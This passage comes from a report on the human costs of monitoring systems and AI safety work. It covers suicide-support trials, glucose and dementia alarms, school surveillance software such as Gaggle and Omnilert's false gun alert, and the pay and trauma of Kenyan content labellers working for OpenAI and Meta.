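Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) reports that adolescents in the programme had fewer suicidal thoughts than the control group after six weeks, but not after 12 months. The programme had no clear effect on suicide attempts, depression or substance use during the first year. An earlier version, tested with 289 adolescents, had no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts, according to *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*, although girls who actually received it reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls.

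The long-term result was much more striking. In 2019, King, Arango and colleagues, in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, matched the participants to national death records 11 to 14 years after they had joined the trial. Arnold Ventures lists the causes of death:

| Cause of death | Usual treatment (225) | Support team (223) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 8 | 0 |
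| Suicide | 3 | 1 |
| Heart infection related to drug use | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic accident | 1 | 0 |
| Homicide | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 2 |

The death rate in the control group was 6.6 times as high, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few deaths (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 29). By a simple comparison of proportions, three more deaths in the support group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The difference in suicides alone, three against one, was not significant. The researchers had not named mortality as a main outcome in advance, and Arnold Ventures warns that the result could be a false positive of the kind that occurs when a study tests many outcomes.

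The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If the result is taken at face value, three months of support prevented one death for every 20 adolescents, even though it had no detectable effect on suicidal thoughts, attempts or depression after a year.

The adults may have helped mainly by getting adolescents to their appointments, since most of the deaths in the control group were drug-related. CrimeSolutions reports that adolescents in the programme attended more therapy sessions in the first year (26.2 against 22.5) and were twice as likely to get outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol (12.1% against 6.0%). The support group had also reported somewhat more drug and alcohol use at the start, which should have worked against the programme. The mortality result is encouraging but needs to be tested in a second trial. Columbia University's *Adapting Youth Nominated Support Team (YST)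 to Prevent Suicide*, with a start date of September 2026, will not provide that test because it is a pilot with 40 participants, has no randomized control group, and adapts the programme to young people on probation.

King told the University of Michigan that if the programme works, she would credit two things: the adolescents choose the adults, and the adults "are not left on their own". Trusted Contact also lets users choose their contact, but it leaves the contact without support. OpenAI tells contacts in its alert that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. King's staff told their adults much the same, but the adults heard it from a professional who had explained the adolescent's treatment to them and would ring again the following week. The adults also had others to share the work with if they were ill or away, unlike a trusted contact.

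The trial also provides little evidence about the burdens of the role. The outcomes CrimeSolutions lists all concern the adolescents, so it is unclear whether the 656 adults slept worse, worried more or were glad to have been asked.

### Parents and glucose alarms

Children with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to take it, and a dose that is slightly too large can make their blood sugar dangerously low overnight. Many families use a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that sends a reading to a phone every few minutes. An alarm sounds when the level leaves a set range, and parents can follow the readings on their own phones from the next room or work.

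Parents value these alarms but are also worn down by them. *Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology*, a 2021 systematic review, found that parents felt reassured by the protection against low blood sugar, particularly overnight. Their children were often less keen. Some felt nagged, and some found the alarms so disruptive at school that they switched them off, leaving their families relying on alarms that were off. In one study in the review, alarm fatigue was the most common barrier to adolescents using the monitors.

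Families still woke several times a night after moving from finger-prick tests to glucose sensors, according to *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review from December 2025. About 70% of parents and other carers described their sleep as fairly bad or very bad, and 30% worried about setting the alarm limits wrongly at night. These figures come from families who use sensors, so they do not show how much of the poor sleep is due to the alarms and how much to the disease. Parents without a sensor may also lie awake or get up to test their child by hand.

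*Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases* (2026) reviews the use of monitors in a group of rare inherited disorders that also cause low blood sugar. It reports less anxiety and better sleep among carers, but false alarms remained a problem. When a child rolls onto the sensor in bed, the pressure can produce a false low reading that wakes the parents. The review also warns that the monitors may replace physical work with the mental work of watching data.

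Families got fewer alarms with some newer systems that adjust the insulin dose automatically. Users reported fewer interruptions at night because their glucose went out of range less often. A chatbot could similarly help the user calm down or reach a helpline before the conversation got bad enough to involve a friend.

Alarms can alert parents to problems at night, but much of their burden comes from worries that alarms can do little to relieve, such as what will happen when the child leaves home. In *Burden in primary informal caregivers of children and adolescents*, carers of children with type 1 diabetes gave their highest Zarit scores to fear of the future, the child's dependence on them, and the feeling that they should be doing more and doing it better.

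### Sensors in the homes of people with dementia

People with dementia may fall, leave a stove on or walk out of the house at night. Sensors that detect these events could let a carer sleep, or go out for an hour without worrying. ATTILA, an English trial, tested whether such equipment helps people with dementia stay in their own homes, and also measured the effect on their carers.

*The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for carers in a trial that randomly assigned 495 people with dementia to a full or a basic package of assistive technology. The full package consisted of the devices and response services that a health or social care professional identified after assessing the person's needs. The basic package contained at most a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm without remote monitoring, a key safe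 and a pendant alarm.

The full package made no measurable difference to the carers. Average Zarit scores at the start were 29.6 in the basic group and 29.3 in the full group, and the groups did not differ significantly after 12 or 24 weeks. Anxiety and depression did not differ either. The researchers looked separately at spouses and at carers who lived with the person, who might have had more to gain, and found no difference there either.

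Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. The basic group could have a pendant alarm too, so the trial compared more equipment with less. The carers' burden was only mild to moderate at the start, which left less room for improvement. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a delay in moving to a care home, not a change in the carers. So many participants had left by two years that the analysis covers only the first six months. Still, this was a fairly large randomized trial, and if the sensors had brought most carers great relief, it should have shown some sign of it. The extra devices did not seem to make carers worse off either, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that alerts always add strain.

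Other studies have been more positive. *A Taxonomy of Mental Health and Technology Needs*, a 2026 overview, cites one in which a system of door, motion and bed sensors reduced carers' anxiety over six months, but only among "engaged users". Carers who found the system irritating had presumably stopped engaging with it, so this result probably overstates the benefit. The overview also cites a study in which GPS trackers reduced burden and delayed the need for round-the-clock supervision, and another in which bed-pressure mats linked to lights and sounds reduced carers' depression and anxiety over 12 weeks.

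In newer projects, software or professionals do more of the monitoring. In *Effect of a Smart Clothes–Assisted Care System for Persons Living With Dementia* (2025), people with dementia wore a sensor vest day and night for six months. Home care nurses monitored the data and advised the family on how to predict the person's behaviour and spend less time supervising. The carer gets advice from someone who has already interpreted the data, which is closer to King's weekly phone calls than to an automated alert.

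In *Using Machine Learning to Identify Features from Home Sensors*, Thomas, Larivière‐Chartier and colleagues (2025) applied machine learning to sensor data from the homes of people with dementia to identify how burdened their carers were. A service could use a tool like this to learn that a carer needs help before the carer asks, though the carer would also be under surveillance. There seems to be no randomized trial yet of whether machine learning in home monitoring reduces the burden on carers.

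### What carries over to chatbot alerts

Most of the carers in these studies live with the person or see them often and know what is wrong, whereas a trusted contact may live in another city and learn of the danger from the alert. The contact's everyday burden should therefore be well below that of the carers in Maple and colleagues' study, where burden rose with closeness and contact. *In-home dementia caregiving is associated with greater psychological burden*, which uses the ATTILA data, also found that carers who lived elsewhere were less burdened than those who lived with the person.

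Distance also makes an alert harder to respond to. A father woken by a glucose alarm can check the reading with a finger-prick, give his child some juice and watch the number rise, while a friend woken by OpenAI's message must judge from a voice on the phone whether the danger has passed.

Alarm fatigue is unlikely to affect most trusted contacts, because few will ever receive more than one or two alerts. It is a more realistic worry for parents on Instagram, where Meta chose a low threshold for sending alerts. A friend acting as a trusted contact instead lacks practice and has to respond correctly the first time, whereas parents of diabetic children learn from hundreds of alarms.

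The watchfulness that follows a crisis probably carries over to contacts alerted by an AI system. A friend who learns from an alert that someone is suicidal may keep checking on them for months. Even a false alarm could have this effect, because the friend can't be sure that a person who insists they are fine is telling the truth. Nor is it safe to assume that contacts will worry less because software is monitoring someone, since the carers in ATTILA showed no such relief.

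Support is probably the easiest part of this research for an AI developer to copy. OpenAI could have a trained person call each contact the day after an alert. In the hypothetical example of a million users, reviewers passed on 1,809 alerts. A 20-minute call to every contact would take about 600 hours, compared with the roughly 900 hours reviewers already spend reading the flagged conversations. Callers could also ask a few questions about sleep and worry, and repeat them two weeks later, when parents in the emergency-visit study were doing worse.

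## School staff who answer monitoring software

School counsellors and principals have some advantages over a trusted contact. They are paid, many are trained to help pupils in distress, and they can often pass a hard case to a colleague. But the software that alerts them covers whole schools, so they get many more alerts than a trusted contact would, on top of an already full workload.

### From a pupil's account to the school office

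*Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes software that runs in the background on school-issued laptops and accounts and flags signs that a pupil may be at risk of self-harm. Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian, Bark and Securly sell it. GoGuardian's product is called Beacon, and its rival Lightspeed Systems sells Lightspeed Alert. About 1,500 American school districts use Gaggle alone, according to Bryan and Lurye's *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (2025), part of a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP).

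Gaggle's own employees check the flags first. The Hechinger Report explains that they alert the school if they think a flag might be serious, and phone school officials if the danger looks imminent. In rare cases when nobody answers, they may ask the police for a welfare check.

Pupils also use school accounts in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, when the school office is empty. So a district that doesn't want police at a family's home at midnight needs an official who will answer the phone at that hour. This standing duty falls on people whose contracts were probably written around the school day.

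The response to an alert can come within minutes. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students and some are getting*, describes an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, that was trying out Lightspeed Alert. Two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Another pupil, who heard the story while interviewing the teacher for the school newspaper, said that staff or police took the two away about five minutes later.

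Staff can often choose between talking to the pupil, ringing the parents and calling the police, but the law sometimes takes that choice away. A law Tennessee passed in 2023 requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. That August, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke about killing Mexicans, made in a chat with friends who had been teasing her about her tan. Police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says they strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". His wish is reasonable, but the law leaves staff little room to make that judgement.

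### How many alerts, and how many are right

The companies rarely disclose how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figures come from a school district's own records. Gaggle alerted the district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, or about four a day, according to data the AP obtained through a public records request. Lurye reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, and that homework set off more than 200 false alarms.

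A precision of a little over a third is much better than the hypothetical chatbot detector's 8%, but Gaggle's service includes human review, so these were presumably the alerts that remained after it. If ruling out a non-issue takes 20 minutes, the roughly 800 non-issues in Lawrence took about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The true figure could be very different, because the AP's analysis counted alerts, not staff time.

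The false alarms also took up pupils' time. The principal's office called in pupils from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so only pupils with copies on their own devices could show that the alert was wrong. Another pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

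The load on an individual member of staff may be modest. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told the investigation's reporters about receiving three or four alerts a month. In about half of the cases, the district contacted the parents immediately. This load is manageable if homework triggers most of the alerts, but a single pupil who is planning suicide can take up a counsellor's whole day and many hours afterwards.

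Staff also become responsible for private material. Gaggle saved screenshots of what triggered each alert, including pupils' accounts of their suicide attempts. The Independent reports that when reporters asked the Vancouver district for records, officials accidentally sent them links to these screenshots, not realising that anyone with a link could open them without a password.

### Whether pupils get help in time

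School staff describe alerts that led to help. The Vancouver counsellor said families often do not know their child is struggling, and that the alerts "open that door". Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. RAND researchers studying these tools interviewed school staff and health care providers and heard about real cases in which the tools had worked, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site.

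These accounts are credible, but they cannot show how many pupils would have got help anyway because a parent noticed or a friend told a teacher. RAND's study was not designed to settle this. CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*, a summary from California's school boards association, quotes the study's description of itself as "a preliminary examination" of how schools use the tools and how people perceive the effects. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that has gone to court over school surveillance, cites the AP's finding that no independent research has confirmed the companies' claims to have saved thousands of lives.

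Figures on what happens after an alert are also hard to interpret. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. According to Lurye, these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation. That is about one alert in seven, which suggests that many alerts concerned pupils who seemed to be in serious danger, but it does not show that the pupils were better off. Sam Boyd, a civil rights lawyer, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

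Districts could test the software by switching it on in randomly chosen schools a year before the others. Suicide is too rare for one district to detect an effect on deaths, but a group of districts could compare emergency visits, referrals to counselling and hours of staff time. They would also need to follow the results for several years because, according to the Vancouver counsellor, pupils "find a workaround" once they know the software is flagging them.

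RAND explains that schools have turned to this software partly because they are short of money and staff. Lightspeed's chief of staff told Lurye that the company's product helps understaffed schools notice early warning signs. The software can read far more than a counsellor could, but someone still has to talk to each pupil it flags, and a school that already has too few counsellors will have more pupils to see and no more staff to see them. The case for buying it is therefore much better where a district also pays for people to respond.

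### The false gun alarm at Kenwood High School

Some schools also use software that analyzes their camera footage. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Several police officers drove up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that they found only the empty bag.

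The school's cameras were connected to gun-detection software from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's monitoring staff review any detection above a set threshold before passing it to the school system. According to a lawsuit that Allen and three friends later filed, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and the company's reviewers forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the school system's account of what happened next:

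| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | The school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

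The people responsible for checking the alert correctly cancelled it within two minutes. The police came anyway because Omnilert's message had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and the principal acted on it without knowing it had been cancelled. The school system says principals receive these messages only "for awareness purposes", which is odd for a message suggesting that someone outside the school has a gun.

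Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. The Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in on Allen's hand. The investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. School officials told the investigators that principals had received in-person training on the system, but could not produce attendance logs.

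The organisations involved mostly defended their own roles. Omnilert said its system had worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The police defended their response, although WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified* describes officers at the scene questioning the alert. The school system stressed that its safety staff had cancelled the alert, and it promised to remind administrators of the procedure. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, also stressed that the principal had contacted the school's officer independently of the safety department.

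The principal's situation resembles Elish's moral crumple zone but doesn't fit it exactly. The principal did not choose the software, its threshold or the format of its messages, but did report a gun without confirming that the alert was still active. A better design would have made that mistake much harder to make, for example by replacing the original picture with a cancellation notice. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that it hold training twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

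Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which detects objects and does not consider a person's race. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which no one can determine by examining the software. Davis told The Banner that, a month after the incident, Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where he had been sitting.

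The Kenwood alert was one of thousands that staff in the district had received since 2023. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. For every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 alerts reached the school system and fewer than four needed the police. In their lawsuit, the students describe this as a false-positive rate above 99%. That overstates the rate, because some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, a principal who reads that there is a 90% chance of a gun has good reason to be frightened, and little way of knowing that almost all such alerts turn out not to need the police.

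Omnilert could send fewer alerts by raising its detection threshold, but it might then miss more guns. WTVF, a Nashville television station, reports that a student injured in a fatal school shooting in the city in January 2025 is suing the company, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he fired. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much its system depends on lighting, distance and camera position. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

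### Lawsuits and contracts in 2026

The Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote. The new software monitors only the district's Google accounts, for signs of self-harm, violence and inappropriate images, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. Unless ManagedMethods has people check its flags, as Gaggle does, school staff will have to do all the triage.

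Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to privacy and press freedom. The district asked the judge, Kathryn Vratil, to dismiss the case because it no longer used Gaggle. She refused, finding that the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered" the behaviour at issue (Dunn, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs in AI surveillance*). The district says it still monitors students to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act.

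Vratil also found that the district had broken Kansas's open records law by delaying its answers to student journalists who asked about the switch. She ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). Because the school district is the defendant, a public body must pay these fees rather than the software's makers. A jury trial is due to begin in January 2027.

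In November 2026, Allen and his three friends, the Kenwood students, sued Omnilert, which built the software, along with the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order stopping the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Whatever the court does, the school system will soon have to decide whether to renew its three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, which runs until 2027.

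*Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, makes more detailed proposals. It says cancellations should go automatically into the police dispatch system, dispatchers should check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers should know when a call began with an AI alert. The first proposal could have stopped the police response at Kenwood without relying on a principal to notice a second text message. The others would probably help too, but they would give dispatchers one more thing to check during an emergency call.

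## Paid workers who read harmful material to make AI safe

Some workers are paid to read or watch violent and sexual material so that an AI system can learn to recognise it. They usually work for an outsourcing company rather than the system's developer. They do this work much earlier than school staff do theirs, since school staff deal with software that is already in use.

### Why a filter needs human labels

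Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, and can reproduce the abuse in that text. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was prone to violent and racist remarks. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) explains that OpenAI could not remove the offending passages by hand because the training data ran to hundreds of billions of words, and a team of hundreds would have needed decades to go through it.

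Builders therefore train a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories. People read a sample of passages and label each one, for example as hate speech, sexual abuse, violence or none of these. Training adjusts the classifier until its output mostly matches the labels. It can then sort passages that nobody has read. OpenAI used its classifier to check ChatGPT's replies before users saw them and to remove toxic text from training data.

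A random sample of internet text would be mostly harmless and teach a classifier little about abuse, so builders have to seek out bad material. The people who label it therefore see a far more disturbing selection of text than ordinary internet users do. They also have to make difficult judgements. One passage from OpenAI described a fictional rape victim who later seemed to respond willingly. The worker labelling it asked OpenAI's researchers whether it still counted as sexual violence, and the document that records the question contains no reply.

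### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

That worker's employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI began sending Sama text in November 2021, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama put around three dozen Kenyan workers on the project and split them into teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and saw payslips and internal documents. Sama disputed much of what the workers said:

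| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker's requests for individual sessions refused | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker who reads 250 passages a shift has just over two minutes for each, too little to read 1,000 words properly, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70 a shift. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and mental health care to Sama.

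OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama reasonably replied that this price also covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. But the lowest-paid workers earned less than Nairobi's minimum wage for receptionists at the time, $1.52 an hour. Ignoring tax, doubling their take-home pay would have raised OpenAI's price by only about a tenth.

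The most junior workers had a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of roughly $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty. But if opting out meant moving to a project without the bonus, they would have lost nearly 30% of their regular pay. All four workers told TIME that the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read.

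Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and Sama and OpenAI gave different accounts of why. That month Sama had begun a separate pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document categorised some of the images as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began, and that it stopped as soon as its East African staff raised concerns. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, there had been a miscommunication, and it had not opened the files.

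Managers told the workers that the OpenAI work was ending because of a TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. This could be true along with the first explanation. The investigation, published on 14 February, covered moderators who watched executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

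The workers had not asked for the project to end. When Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to harmful content, one recalled answering, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

### Outsourcing in 2025 and 2026

About 35,000 people worked in outsourcing in Kenya in mid-2025. A consultancy cited in The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) thought that number could reach 100,000 within three or four years with government help. Many of these jobs are harmless, such as identifying whales in pictures. The disturbing work goes to data workers and to content moderators, who remove material from social media. The two jobs overlap because moderators' decisions often become training data too.

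Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 but kept labelling images and video for Meta. In February 2026, some of its workers told Swedish journalists that they had seen people undressing and having sex in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama then made 1,108 people redundant, with six days' notice according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. The company had tried unsuccessfully to negotiate with Meta, as Caleb Sama (2026) reports in *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya*. Other workers may well conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking to journalists, although the timing does not prove that Meta was punishing anyone.

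Labelling this footage was not necessarily a safety role, since much of it trains the product's ordinary features, but it shows how easily an AI company can leave a contractor. Meta did not have to lay off any of its own staff, and it can buy the same work elsewhere. According to *New Global Safety Standards Aim to Protect AI's Most Traumatized Workers* (Perrigo, 2025), after the 2022 investigation led to lawsuits in Kenya, Meta moved moderation to a contractor in Ghana, where pay and conditions are reportedly worse.

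The chain of contractors between an AI company and the workers can be even longer. The Decoder describes Chinese AI firms whose subcontractors run Kenyan labelling teams through WhatsApp groups and post daily performance rankings. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, said these arrangements make it nearly impossible to hold anyone accountable.

The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines in 2024, 17 of them at firms working for OpenAI. In Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, moderators in Colombia and Kenya say they have 7 to 12 seconds for each case and review 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take less than three and a half hours. The shortest times may apply only to some material, but a moderator who reviews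 1,000 cases in eight hours still has less than 30 seconds for each.

Bonuses pressure workers to keep up the pace. They made up as much as 70% of pay for some workers, and 72% for one man in Ghana, whose basic salary did not cover his needs. A worker on such terms who stops for ten minutes after a distressing video may lose income. Equidem recommends capping performance bonuses at 25% of total pay, which would make that loss much smaller. The work can also stop altogether. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator says her employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, with no stable income.

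Most of these workers sign nondisclosure agreements. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* had nightmares about the material but feared that discussing it in therapy would break the agreement. The agreement may not forbid this, but a worker without a lawyer has no safe way to find out. Builders have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, particularly when the footage shows strangers undressing. They could protect those people and still state plainly that workers may talk to doctors, lawyers and labour inspectors.

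### The Kenyan lawsuits

Much of the public evidence about this work comes from three lawsuits in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, brought the first in May 2022. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he alleges that the job advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and gave no warning of what he would see. Doctors later diagnosed him with PTSD and severe depression. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union, but says it did so because he had bullied colleagues.

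In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias describes the second suit, which 183 moderators filed in March 2023 after Sama closed its moderation centre. They allege that they were unfairly dismissed and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. In both suits, Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. The labour court disagreed, and in the second case held that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's software. In 2023 the court also issued an interim order requiring Facebook to provide them with psychiatric care.

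The moderators' pay was low by international standards. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that some of the 185 claimants earned $414 a month. Their court papers put this at about $2.20 an hour, against $18 to $20 for moderators in Europe and the United States. Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, defended local pay levels by saying that paying much more would "distort local labor markets". That may justify not paying American wages in Nairobi, but it hardly explains why a worker with PTSD should have only about 50,000 shillings (roughly $390) of medical cover.

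*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with PTSD, anxiety or depression. Of those he examined, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms lasting at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. Kanyanya concluded that their work was the main cause. The moderators at first had 70 seconds to judge each item, and later 50.

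These figures do not measure the rate of illness among moderators in general. Everyone examined was a claimant with money at stake, and a PTSD diagnosis relies heavily on what the patient reports. The claimants had also lost their jobs, and some had lost their work permits. Some may also have had earlier traumas. *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, an essay by Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator who grew up amid the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria, points out that many African moderators come from regions with histories of conflict. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the illness the videos caused.

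Self-selection is probably less of a problem here than in most lawsuits, though, because the claimants seem to include a large share of the workforce: 183 people sued, and the closure eliminated a little over 200 jobs. The diagnoses are good evidence that many people at this workplace became seriously ill, but studies of moderators who are not suing are a better guide to how common such illness is elsewhere.

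Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals at the workplace looked after the moderators' mental health. Mediation failed in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop both cases. Mwananchi reports that Meta then asked the labour court to wait for the Supreme Court, and that the judge refused. He was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). He seems not to have ruled since, more than four years after Motaung sued.

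The third suit is closer to AI training. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that former Sama workers sued in August 2026 over their work on material that included smart-glasses footage. One worker says that on his first day his screen showed only sexual content, which was not in his job description, and that when he protested he was given a nondisclosure agreement to sign. Court filings show that the working day grew from seven hours to almost eight and a half, while the break shrank from 46 minutes to 30. The workers want the court to strike down the nondisclosure agreement and award them 100 million shillings (almost $800,000) each.

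The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a petition by 35 Kenyan tech workers against a bill that they say puts foreign investment ahead of workers' rights. They also say the president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, which supported the petition, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

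### The union protocols

In June 2025 the Global Trade Union Alliance for Content Moderators published eight protocols that it wants technology companies to adopt:

- limits on daily exposure to traumatic content;
- an end to unrealistic quotas and productivity targets;
- mental health support at any hour, continuing for at least two years after a moderator leaves;
- living wages;
- workplace democracy;
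- mental health training for moderators and their supervisors;
- protections for migrant workers;
- the right to form or join a union.

The protocol's demand for support after workers leave would make the most difference to those like the workers in Nairobi, whose symptoms outlasted their jobs. It is also the hardest demand for a contractor to meet. An outsourcing firm that has just lost its main client has little money for two years of therapy, so the protocol would probably work only if the AI's builder paid into a fund from the start.

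No major technology company appears to have signed up to the protocols. Meta and TikTok did not immediately answer Perrigo's questions. Accenture, which employs moderators for Meta in the Philippines, said its employees' wellbeing was a top priority. The Canadian outsourcing firm Telus said it believed it already complied with all eight protocols.

Berfin Sirin Tunc, who moderates TikTok videos for Telus in Turkey, earned a little over $4 an hour and said that all her colleagues were in debt. She could take 150 minutes of "wellness breaks" a week but felt pressed for time during them. Telus replied that moderators must take at least 90 minutes of breaks in each eight-hour shift, and that less than 5% of the TikTok material was disturbing. At the pace Equidem's interviewees described, 5% would be 35 to 50 disturbing items a day.

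Telus's record in Spain is also in dispute. It cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended, on terms agreed with the main unions. A smaller union went to court in September 2026 to have the redundancies cancelled, calling them retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of those affected had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. No independent audit has yet tested whether Telus meets the protocols, so its statement remains unverified.

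### Workers who value the job

Many of the people who describe harm from this work also wanted to keep it. One claimant in the Kenyan lawsuits watched a video of a massacre on his first day and carried on because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. Malgwi writes that moderation is among the few well-paid office jobs open to young graduates in many African countries, which makes it hard to leave even as their health gets worse. This complicates any argument that the work is simply exploitation. If a builder responds to bad publicity by cancelling the contract, the workers are no longer exposed to the material, but they also lose their wages and usually their counselling.

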